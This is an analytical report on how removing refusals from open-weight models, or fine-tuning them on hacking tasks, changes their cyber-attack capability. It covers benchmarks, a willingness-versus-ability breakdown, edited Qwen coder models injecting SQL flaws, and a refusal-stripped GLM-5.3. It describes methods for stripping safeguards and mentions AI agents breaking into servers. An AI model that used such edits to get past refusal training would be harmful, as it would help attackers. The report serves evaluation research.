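# The uncertain effect of model modification on attackers' cyber capability

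## What can be changed in an open-weight model, and what cyber tests measure

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. People change these models for ordinary reasons, such as making them better at a language with few speakers or at the work of a specialised profession. Two kinds of change matter for computer security. A user can weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or train it further on hacking exercises. The effect of either change on what an attacker can do with the model depends on what the model could already do, how well the change works and how testers measure the result, and some changes make a model worse.

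The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of leading models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of mid-2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Weights, refusals and release

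CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that represent what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, whereas the developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps them private and lets customers use the model only through the developer's own interface. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. People can modify the model without either, because the weights are enough to run it and train it further.

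Most developers also use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This is difficult in computer security because defenders often need the same code as intruders to prove that a flaw is real. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation. According to CBS News, the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken the analysis for an attack and blocked it.

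The developer of a closed model can also protect it by monitoring how customers use it, screening requests and answers with separate programs, and banning accounts. These measures require control over access, and AISI notes that the developer permanently loses them on releasing the weights. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove those effects through further training or editing. Any effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data are also included in the download. Whether filtering can work for hacking is an open question because offensive and defensive skills overlap so closely.

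A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing those copies.

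### Two kinds of modification

Here, a modification is any lasting change to a released model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of gpt-oss conducted before its release in August 2025, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish training a model to stop refusing from training it to be better in a dangerous field.

A refusal-removing edit, commonly called "abliteration" (from "ablation" and "obliteration"), changes a model's weights so that it stops declining requests. The editor tries to leave everything else the model has learned unchanged. The edit teaches the model nothing about computer security, and *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code-writing models, concluded that it makes existing ability available but does not add any.

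Fine-tuning on cyber tasks continues the model's training on examples or exercises from the field to improve its ability. This tends to be the more demanding modification. Wallace and colleagues set out to imitate an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect suitable training material and can spend millions of dollars on computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

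A modification meant to change a model's willingness to help can also change its ability, and vice versa. Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that models without their refusals can show measurable losses in performance. A tester therefore can't tell what a modification did from its purpose alone, and has to measure both willingness and ability after either kind.

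Some open-weight models rarely refuse cyber tasks, so an edit that removes refusals would make them very little more willing to do such tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 task phases, some of which called for a proof that a flaw is real or for a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every request of those two types. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. The closed and open-weight models ran inside different software, which may explain some of the difference, but other testers have seen much the same. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting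 attacks.

Developers rarely publish tests of modified versions of their models. A typical release document reports how often the model refuses unsafe requests as shipped, but Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will not use the model as shipped. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, as a priority.

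Attackers can use models that someone else has modified. One person can modify a model and share it with many others, and thousands of modified models already circulate. But Tse and colleagues judge that fine-tuning the largest models, or even running them, takes enough computing power and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors.

### What counts as a pass

Claims about a model's hacking ability rest on four types of test, and a "pass" means something different in each.

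The simplest cyber tests are sets of questions with fixed answers, often multiple-choice. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 got more than 90% right on TACTL-183, a set of questions about offensive security from the American research organisation MITRE. That was a high score for early 2025, but it measured only knowledge. AISI reports that no model before April 2025 could complete any of its expert-level practical tasks.

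Those practical tasks are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which security professionals also use for training and competition. The model runs commands in an isolated computer environment to find and exploit a weakness. This reveals a hidden string, the flag, which the model submits as proof. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes the scoring for Cybench, a collection of 39 CTFs from past competitions. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, the model may submit up to three times, and the testers run the whole set three times and average the results. Finding a flag in one run out of three therefore earns a third of a point for that task, and partial progress earns nothing. CTFs have become much easier for the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. It also notes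 that even expert CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps.

Exploit-development benchmarks require the model to turn a known flaw in real software into an exploit, which is code that lets an attacker make use of the flaw. They differ considerably in how far the model must get. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) distinguishes CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce a flaw, from benchmarks that require full exploit development. A model succeeds on CyberGym mainly by making the faulty program crash, which is far short of controlling it. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to calling both crashing and controlling a program "exploitation". Their benchmark takes 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and grades each attempt on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The model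 starts with a description of the flaw and the official fix, so the benchmark measures how well it builds exploits but not how well it finds flaws.

With this kind of partial credit, a percentage score is easy to misread as the share of flaws for which a model built a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached the top step, full code execution, on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that step on an average of 20.

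A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. The most common one in published results is AISI's "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from gaining a first foothold to stealing protected data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Strictly, a model passes only if it completes the attack, but testers mostly report how far it got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones to score progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

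Cyber ranges are the tests closest to real attacks, but they are still easier. Nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers have made sure that a route through exists. AISI also cannot tell from the step count whether a model that stalls at step 11 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. This matters especially for modified models, since a modification might affect one of these abilities and not the other.

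### Scaffold, elicitation and configuration

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keeps track of what it has done and gives it repeated turns. Changing the scaffold can change the result even when the weights stay the same. Lee and Brumley ran the same models in a plain common scaffold and in the software that each model's vendor supplies. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 took partial control of the program in the common scaffold and achieved full code execution in its vendor's scaffold.

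Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, for example by rewording instructions or letting it reason for longer. A test with too little elicitation understates what the model can do. AISI says it made no special elicitation effort when comparing open-weight models with closed ones, and that its figures probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly. Testers can also overdo elicitation by tuning their set-up to the same tasks on which they report a score. A comparison between a modified and an unmodified model is misleading if one received more elicitation than the other.

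It therefore makes sense to report every score with its configuration, meaning the combination of model, modification, scaffold, computing budget and test that produced it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, advises testers to record even which company ran the model for them, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies.

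### Three meanings of "more capable"

Someone who says that a modification made a model "more capable" of hacking may mean one of three things. The first is that the model attempts more of the tasks it receives. Refusals lower this attempt rate. The second is that the model completes more of the tasks it attempts, which is its success when attempted. (The share of all tasks solved is the product of these two rates.) The third, which matters most for security, is that a real attacker can now achieve something they could not have achieved without the modified model. Researchers call this uplift.

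One modification can move these measures in different directions. If an edit removes a model's refusals but slightly damages its reasoning, the attempt rate rises and success when attempted falls, so the total number of solved tasks could go up or down. Uplift might not change at all if the attacker already had another model that was just as good and just as willing. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared their modified gpt-oss with other available models to find out what its release would add to what attackers already had. Fine-tuning on CTFs could raise success on CTFs but do little for an intruder who faces an alert defender. Test scores could also stay flat while uplift rises. AISI got past the occasional refusals of one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by trying the task again, so removing those refusals would hardly have changed its score, but it might have helped a less persistent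 user who would otherwise have given up.

The question is how far a given modification changes the attempt rate, success when attempted and uplift, compared with the unmodified model in an otherwise identical configuration. Benchmarks can measure the first two. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary means such as a web search, and such studies are slow enough that the models can change before they finish. The American research organisation RAND gave novices and technically skilled people the leading chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours for a set of CTFs. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the chatbots brought no statistically significant uplift and that participants almost never solved the harder tasks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to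 newer models in an agent scaffold, with a person doing little more than restarting stuck processes. The agents solved every task in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The models, the scaffold and the human's role had all changed between the two rounds, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

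## Telling willingness from ability

A model's score S, the share of all tasks it solves, is its attempt rate A times its success when attempted C. When a modification changes the score, simple arithmetic separates the effect of willingness from the effect of ability. With primes marking the modified model, the change in score is:

S′ − S = (A′ − A) × C + A′ × (C′ − C)

The first term is the willingness part, which is how much the score would have risen if the model had attempted more tasks and done them as well as before. The second term is the ability part, which is the change in how well the model does the tasks it now attempts.

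A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether refusals are counted. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked unmodified models to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempted 47 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine, which is 19% of its attempts but only 7% of all runs. The paper's headline rates leave out refusals, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the small open-weight Qwen3.6-27B level at 33%. Over all runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 15%, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs. The rate over all runs is the relevant one for someone who plans to use a model unmodified, while the rate over attempted runs is the relevant one for someone who plans to remove the refusals first.

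The formula above is one of several ways to divide the change. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the general method in 1955 to measure how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in their age, sex or race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain that the result depends on which group is the reference, and that Kitagawa also had a version with a third term for the interaction. Here, one could just as well multiply the extra attempts by the modified model's success rate C′ and the change in ability by the original attempt rate A. The two versions give the same total but can assign quite different shares to ability.

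### Two traps

If the original model refuses every task, the formula gives a total but can't divide it between willingness and ability. A is zero, so the score is zero whatever the value of C, and no test of that model on those tasks can reveal C. If the modified model attempts every task, the willingness part is C and the ability part is C′ − C, which add up to C′ for any value of C. The alternative version is worse because it multiplies the change in ability by an attempt rate of zero, and so attributes the whole improvement to willingness even if the modification made the model much more skilled.

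The other problem is that the tasks a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it attempts. Suppose a model attempts only the easier half of a test and solves 90% of those tasks. After a modification, it attempts the whole test and solves 70%. Its score could fall this way without any loss of ability, if it still solves 90% of the easier half and solves 50% of the harder half, which it used to refuse.

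Refusals depend on the type of task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of legitimate defensive requests, found that models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. This complicates comparisons between models. In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37.6% of the requests that the designers class as safe and succeeded on 78.1% of those it accepted. Opus 4.8 accepted more and succeeded on 60.3% of those. The researchers attribute the gap to ability, which may be mostly right, but some of it could arise because the two models attempted different sets of tasks.

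Medical statisticians call both problems "truncation by death". If a trial measures quality of life a year after treatment, the outcome is undefined for patients who have died by then. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, explain that comparing the survivors of two treatments doesn't show the treatment's effect, because the two groups of survivors may be different kinds of patients. The usual remedy is to estimate the effect for patients who would have survived under either treatment. Doctors cannot identify these patients, since each patient gets only one treatment, but testers of AI models can give the same task to the original and the modified model and compare success on the tasks that both attempt. This solves the second problem but not the first, where no such tasks exist.

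To avoid the first trap, a tester can measure ability in a setting where the original model does not refuse. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 20 web-security challenges in two forms. They measured proficiency P when the target was an obvious practice exercise, and refusal rate R when it appeared to be a live website. They defined a model's utility as P × (1 − R), which is S = A × C with the two factors measured separately. GPT-5.2 scored 0% because it refused every challenge that appeared to involve a live website. Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of them but scored 2%, because it could hardly do the practice exercises. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%, but dividing each score by the model's attempt rate (1 − R) gives a proficiency of around 85% for both. The method assumes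 that a model would do as well on the challenges it refuses as on their practice versions, which is reasonable here because the underlying pages were identical.

Even the attempt rate is hard to count. A model's reply can decline a request, say that the model lacks the means to carry it out, or do both, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the two separately. In *CyberDualEval*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra produced working results in 12 task phases that the researchers had recorded as refused. Refusals can also come from outside the model. All ten that the benchmark recorded for the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from a filter run by the company hosting it. Someone running the weights on their own machine would not encounter that filter, so they would have had no refusals to remove.

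### An experiment on three sizes of one model

For *Willing but Unable*, researchers in Italy, Portugal and the United States edited three code-writing models to remove their refusals. The models were the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions (3B, 7B and 14B) of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight family from 2024. The researchers wanted correctly labelled faulty code to train software that detects flaws, and refusals made it harder to get.

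Each prompt contained a piece of safe Python code, a description of what the code did, and an instruction to rewrite it with a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert their own commands into a program's database queries. The safe code came from two existing datasets. PromSec supplied 20 samples, mostly longer web applications with several pages, and SafeCoder supplied 50 shorter snippets. The researchers ran all 70 prompts three times on the original and edited versions of each model, producing 1,260 outputs.

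Before the edit, the 14B refused every prompt in every run. The 7B refused 73% of the PromSec prompts but only 5% of the SafeCoder prompts, although the instruction and the flaw were the same. The 3B refused none of the PromSec prompts and 7% of the SafeCoder prompts. After the edit, the only refusal was a single output from the 3B. The edited 14B produced the flaw in 88% of PromSec outputs and 97% of SafeCoder outputs, the 7B in 90% and 89%, and the 3B in only 25% and 48%.

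The published percentages convert into counts, and these show what the experiment can and cannot reveal about ability:

| Model and dataset | Attempted before the edit | Success when attempted, before | Success when attempted, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, PromSec | 60 of 60 | 19 of 60 (32%) | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| 3B, SafeCoder | 140 of 150 | 75 of 140 (54%) | 72 of 150 (48%) |
| 7B, PromSec | 16 of 60 | 13 of 16 (81%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
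| 7B, SafeCoder | 143 of 150 | 141 of 143 (99%) | 134 of 150 (89%) |
| 14B, PromSec | 0 of 60 | cannot be observed | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| 14B, SafeCoder | 0 of 150 | cannot be observed | 145 of 150 (97%) |

The reliability of these numbers depends on how the researchers classified the outputs. A program first identified refusals by their wording. When the researchers read 100 outputs, they found that it had missed three refusals and raised no false alarms. Software then confirmed that the remaining outputs contained valid Python, and three automatic code scanners checked them for the flaw. If at least one scanner flagged an output, two of the researchers labelled it independently. They agreed about 90% of the time at first and settled the other cases by discussion.

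The scanners often disagreed. Of the 630 outputs from the edited models, 473 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 71 by all three. Human review was supposed to settle the disagreements, but the published totals imply that it confirmed all 473, so in practice an output counted as a success if any one scanner flagged it. That includes 125 outputs flagged only by Bandit, the least discriminating of the three, which flags certain code patterns whether or not an outsider could control the input.

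Nobody systematically checked the 157 outputs that no scanner flagged. The 3B produced 123 of them, so missed flaws could have made it look worse than it is and exaggerated the gap between model sizes. The researchers are therefore wrong to argue that missed flaws would only make the gap look smaller. They read some of the 3B's failures and found that it had copied the safe code and added a comment, or had changed the wrong part of the function. These are real failures, so the gap is probably not an artefact of the scanners, but its exact size is less certain than the percentages make it appear.

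### One edit, two very different effects

The 7B shows most clearly how an edit can change a score without changing ability. If we assume for simplicity that the model succeeds on 90% of the tasks it attempts, on both datasets and both before and after the edit, its score depends only on how many tasks it attempts. The original model attempts 27% of the PromSec prompts, so it scores 0.27 × 0.9, or about 0.24. It attempts 95% of the SafeCoder prompts, so it scores about 0.86 there. The edited model attempts everything and scores 0.90 on both. A tester who used only PromSec would therefore report that the edit nearly quadrupled the model's score, while one who used only SafeCoder would report a gain of four points from the same edit.

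On PromSec, the measured score rose by 68.3 points, from 21.7% to 90.0%. The formula assigns 59.6 of these points to willingness and 8.8 to ability, while the alternative version assigns 66.0 and 2.3. The choice of version hardly matters here, since both assign most of the rise to willingness. It is also doubtful that ability rose. The figure for C before the edit rests on 16 attempts, five or six in each run, and even if these were fully independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 93%.

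The second trap isn't serious on PromSec, because the refused prompts can't have been much harder than the others. The edited 7B model failed on only six of 60 outputs, so it must have succeeded on at least 38 of the 44 that the original had refused.

On SafeCoder the score fell from 94.0% to 89.3%, even though the edited model refused nothing. The willingness part of the change is a gain of 4.6 points, and the ability part is a loss of 9.3. The original model failed on two of the 143 prompts it attempted, and the edited model failed on 16 of 150. Some of the extra failures may be noise, because the edited model's score varied considerably between runs (a standard deviation of 5.8 points) and the three runs reused the same 50 snippets. They could also reflect slight damage from the edit. A tester who looked only at total scores would see a small decline and might conclude that the edit had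 done very little, even though it had removed all the refusals and the edited model failed more often on the prompts it attempted.

### Does removing refusals create ability?

The edit suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusal. This fits the conclusion of *Willing but Unable* that the edit unlocks existing ability but adds none.

The evidence that the edit creates no ability comes mainly from the 3B model. This model refused so rarely that the edit could have raised its score noticeably only by making it better at the task. Instead, its success rate fell slightly on both datasets. The edited model's results on PromSec varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the tests could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

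The evidence that the edit unlocks existing ability is good for the 7B, which did about as well on the PromSec prompts it had refused as on those it had accepted. There is no direct evidence for the 14B, which changed the most, from 0% to 88% and 97%. The first trap applies to its original ability. The edit very likely unlocked existing ability here too, because it would be strange if the 14B had been unable to do something that the unedited 7B did in 141 of 143 attempts. But this is an inference from another model, and it works only because the task was easy enough for the 7B. It would not work for a hard task that no comparable model can be seen to attempt.

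*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, with versions whose refusals had been removed. The tasks were defensive, such as finding and repairing flaws. The score, like the one Jones and colleagues use, is the share of usable answers multiplied by the quality of those answers. In several of the tests the original models rarely refused, so any change in the score had to come from quality.

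Answer quality fell for Gemma and rose for Qwen. The original Gemma correctly named the type of flaw in a piece of code 23% of the time when asked in neutral words, and the edited version 18%, although both gave usable answers to about 97% of such requests overall. The original Qwen put a correct line first in 4.1% of cases when asked to point to the faulty line, and the edited version in 7.0%. The Qwen result counts against "creates none" if that phrase means that the success rate on attempted tasks never rises.

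The original Qwen's disadvantage seems more likely to reflect a side effect of the edit than the original holding back by giving vaguer answers without openly refusing. If security language made the original hold back, its disadvantage should have been largest when the prompt used such language. It was smallest, at 2.0 points, when the prompt used professional security terms, and largest, at 3.4 points, under neutral wording. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) also reports that the same kind of edit made one model less confident and another more confident in predictions about share prices, which have nothing to do with refusals. Holding back is still a real weakness of the method, because C covers everything that happens once a model has not refused, so the formula would count a change in willingness as a change in ability.

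So the claim holds for large effects, since none of these edits enabled a model to do a task it could not do before. It is too strong if applied to every effect, because the success rate on attempted tasks can rise or fall by a few points.

### How far the experiment reaches

*Willing but Unable* covers a single model family, and other models may refuse differently. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-Coder did not refuse the prompts, so an edit would have had no refusals to remove. The researchers also tuned the edit separately for each size of model and redid any edit that failed a quality check. The results therefore apply to carefully made edits, and a carelessly edited model downloaded from a stranger could perform worse.

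All the models ran in a compressed form that fits on an ordinary laptop. This is realistic for many users, but compression can change how a model behaves, particularly a small one. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at full precision, so part of the 3B model's weakness could come from the compression.

The largest gap is between the task and an actual attack. The models received working code and the name of the flaw to put into it, and SQL injection is one of the best-documented flaws. An intruder instead has to find a flaw in someone else's software and exploit it. The researchers also had no tests to confirm that the rewritten programs still worked, and they did not try to exploit the flaws. The 97% success rate therefore means that the edited 14B model almost always wrote code that at least one scanner and two reviewers considered vulnerable. The model could succeed far less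 often at breaking into a system, and the experiment gives no way to estimate how often.

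## What removing refusals does to a model's other abilities

*Beyond Refusal* found that removing refusals changed the quality of answers by a few points, lowering it in one model and raising it in another. In principle, the edit should not change how often a model succeeds at the tasks it attempts. The quality probably shifted because refusals depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as the model's other behaviors.

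### Why an edit aimed at refusals can affect other behaviour

Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. A property of the text, such as being in French or asking for something dangerous, usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single pattern largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The model declines when this pattern is strong, and suppressing the pattern makes it answer. A refusal-removing edit changes the weights so that the model can no longer use this pattern.

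Other patterns can share numbers with the refusal pattern, and the edit weakens those patterns too. In the simplest picture, the damage depends only on the overlap c (the cosine of the angle between the two patterns), which runs from 0 for patterns with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If the edit removes the refusal pattern completely, the other pattern keeps 1 − c² of its strength. It loses 1% at an overlap of 0.1, 9% at 0.3, and about half at 0.7.

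Most of what a model has learned should therefore survive. If the activations consist of 5,000 numbers, two patterns picked at random typically overlap by about 0.014, so removing one takes away one five-thousandth of the other's strength. But the patterns that matter here are not random, because refusal training ties refusal to subjects such as malware, and perhaps also to general habits, such as doubting a questioner's premise or admitting that there is no good answer. Abilities that draw on those subjects and habits are the most likely to suffer. On this account, exploit writing is at more risk than chemistry homework. The effect is harder to predict because later layers can compensate for a weakened pattern or make the error worse.

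*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews later research which found that refusal in newer models involves several patterns, some of them specific to one category of harmful request. An edit then has to remove more, which creates more opportunities for overlap with patterns the model uses for other abilities. Damage may still be limited, according to the same review, because models appear to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An edited model can therefore still recognise a dangerous request and have the knowledge to answer it.

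Overlap between refusal and other abilities explains how side effects can arise, but predicting them for a given model requires measuring that overlap for each ability of interest. In practice, testers look for damage in the model's output, and their results depend a good deal on which tests they use.

### How a small average change can hide a large loss

A common check compares the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to each possible next word. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

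D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for the word x, q(x) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all possible words. D is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Testers average D over a set of prompts and take a small average as a sign that the edit did no harm.

The average divergence can hide severe damage to a small share of prompts. Suppose the edit ruins the model's answers on 2% of the prompts, where the divergence is 1, and the divergence on the other 98% is 0.01. The average is about 0.03, which looks harmless. If the test set contains no prompts of the first kind, the average will be 0.01 however bad the damage is.

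The check can also fail because a small change in probability is enough to reverse some answers. Suppose a model is choosing between a true and a false answer and gives the true one a probability of 55%. An edit that lowers this to 45% makes the model's answer wrong, but the divergence is only 0.02. An edit could do this to every close question in a test and still pass the check.

Something like this seems to happen with two well-known sets of questions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. TruthfulQA asks questions to which a popular answer is false, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and a widely downloaded copy without refusals scored as follows:

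| Test | Original | Copy without refusals | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.4% | 83.8% | −0.7 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 84.6% | 84.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.5% | 77.1% | −1.4 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 40.3% | 34.5% | −5.8 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options | 58.3% | 51.4% | −6.9 |

The overall loss on MMLU is small enough to be noise, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the larger loss on TruthfulQA. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, right answers fell from 329 to 282 out of 817, a loss of one in seven.

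More careful edits do less harm, but they still lower scores on TruthfulQA. When Arditi and colleagues edited 13 models, scores on MMLU and other general tests stayed within the margin of error, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Llama-3-70B, for example, went from 61.8% to 59.5%. The downloaded copy of Qwen3.5-27B lost about twice as many points as the worst of the 13. Its maker calls the edit crude, which may explain the larger drop, but Qwen3.5-27B is also a much newer model.

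Part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores could be an artefact of the format, because a test-taker can often find the right option from the wording of the options alone. But the drop persisted when testers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model only two options per question, one true and one false. The model preferred the true option 49.9% of the time before the edit and 46.3% after it. The testers also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time on the original model and 86.7% on the edited version. The edited model had apparently kept its knowledge but became more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. Its average divergence from the original on ordinary prompts was just 0.034.

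The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The original Qwen model asserted something false in 18.6% of 790 answers, and the edited version did so in 30.6%. The rate rose from 42.2% to 47.7% for a Llama model and did not rise for a Gemma model. AI models graded these answers and agreed imperfectly with human graders, and the testers edited each model once. It is therefore clearer that the rate rose, at least for Qwen, than how much it rose.

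TruthfulQA's questions don't involve hacking, so its scores don't measure cyber capability, but the same weakness could matter on cyber tasks. An AI agent on a long task acts on its own claims, for instance that a flaw exists or that the last step worked. If an edit makes a model more likely to state falsehoods, the agent could spend hours on a flaw that doesn't exist. It is equally possible that edited models check their work as well as before, because running a command gives feedback that a trivia question doesn't, and only tests on cyber tasks can show which is true.

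### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

The main test on a highly capable model comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

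Two benchmarks were used to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publication, reports that on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The other benchmark, developed by Anthropic, has 100 binary-exploitation tasks in which the model must take control of the way a real open-source program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Neither gap is large enough to establish that Mythos Preview is the better model.

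The US government's CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on ExploitBench, far above Anthropic's 12.2%. The blogger Vonk (2026) explains in *Open weights, no brakes* that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits and divided by all attempts. Comparing a CAISI score from before the edit with an Anthropic score from after it would therefore show a large drop even if the edit had no effect.

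Fasano and colleagues then made their own copy of GLM-5.3 without refusals. They measured its refusals on JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three collections of harmful requests of many kinds. The results, as ITmedia and Vonk report them, were these:

| Measure | Original GLM-5.3 | Copy without refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, JailbreakBench | over 90% | about 3% |
| Refusals, HarmBench | over 90% | about 2% |
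| Refusals, StrongREJECT | over 90% | 12% |
| Science questions | reference | equivalent |
| Complete exploits, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 | no separate figure |
| Binary exploitation | 4 of 100 | no separate figure |
| Some cyber tests, unnamed | reference | lower by a few percent |

Other press accounts give different refusal rates for the copy. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) mentions only the 3% and 2% rates, which makes the edit look more thorough than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6%, along with 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. The average of 3, 2 and 12 is 5.7, so the 6% is probably the mean of the three collections. If so, the accounts agree, and the copy's refusal rate depends on which requests it received.

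The cyber result is much vaguer. ITmedia writes that the copy lost only a few percent in part of the cyber evaluation but doesn't name the tests, and Kumari and Vonk give no cyber score for the copy. The figures of 50 in 410 and 4 in 100 therefore describe the original and shouldn't be quoted for the copy. The same applies to the sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked alongside GLM-5.3 and it found previously unknown flaws in a popular browser.

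"A few percent" could mean a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If the copy succeeded 3% less often than the original, it would build 48 or 49 exploits on ExploitBench where the original built 50, a negligible difference. If its score fell by three percentage points, from 12.2% to 9.2%, it would build 38, about a quarter fewer. On the binary-exploitation tasks, a three-point drop would leave it with one success where the original had four.

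These benchmarks could also miss a real loss. If the copy made 410 attempts on ExploitBench to build those 38 exploits, and we treat the attempts as independent, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The binary-exploitation tasks are even less sensitive, because a fall from four successes to none would not be statistically significant. A benchmark on which the original model rarely succeeds can show that the model has some ability, but is poor at measuring how much of that ability an edit destroys.

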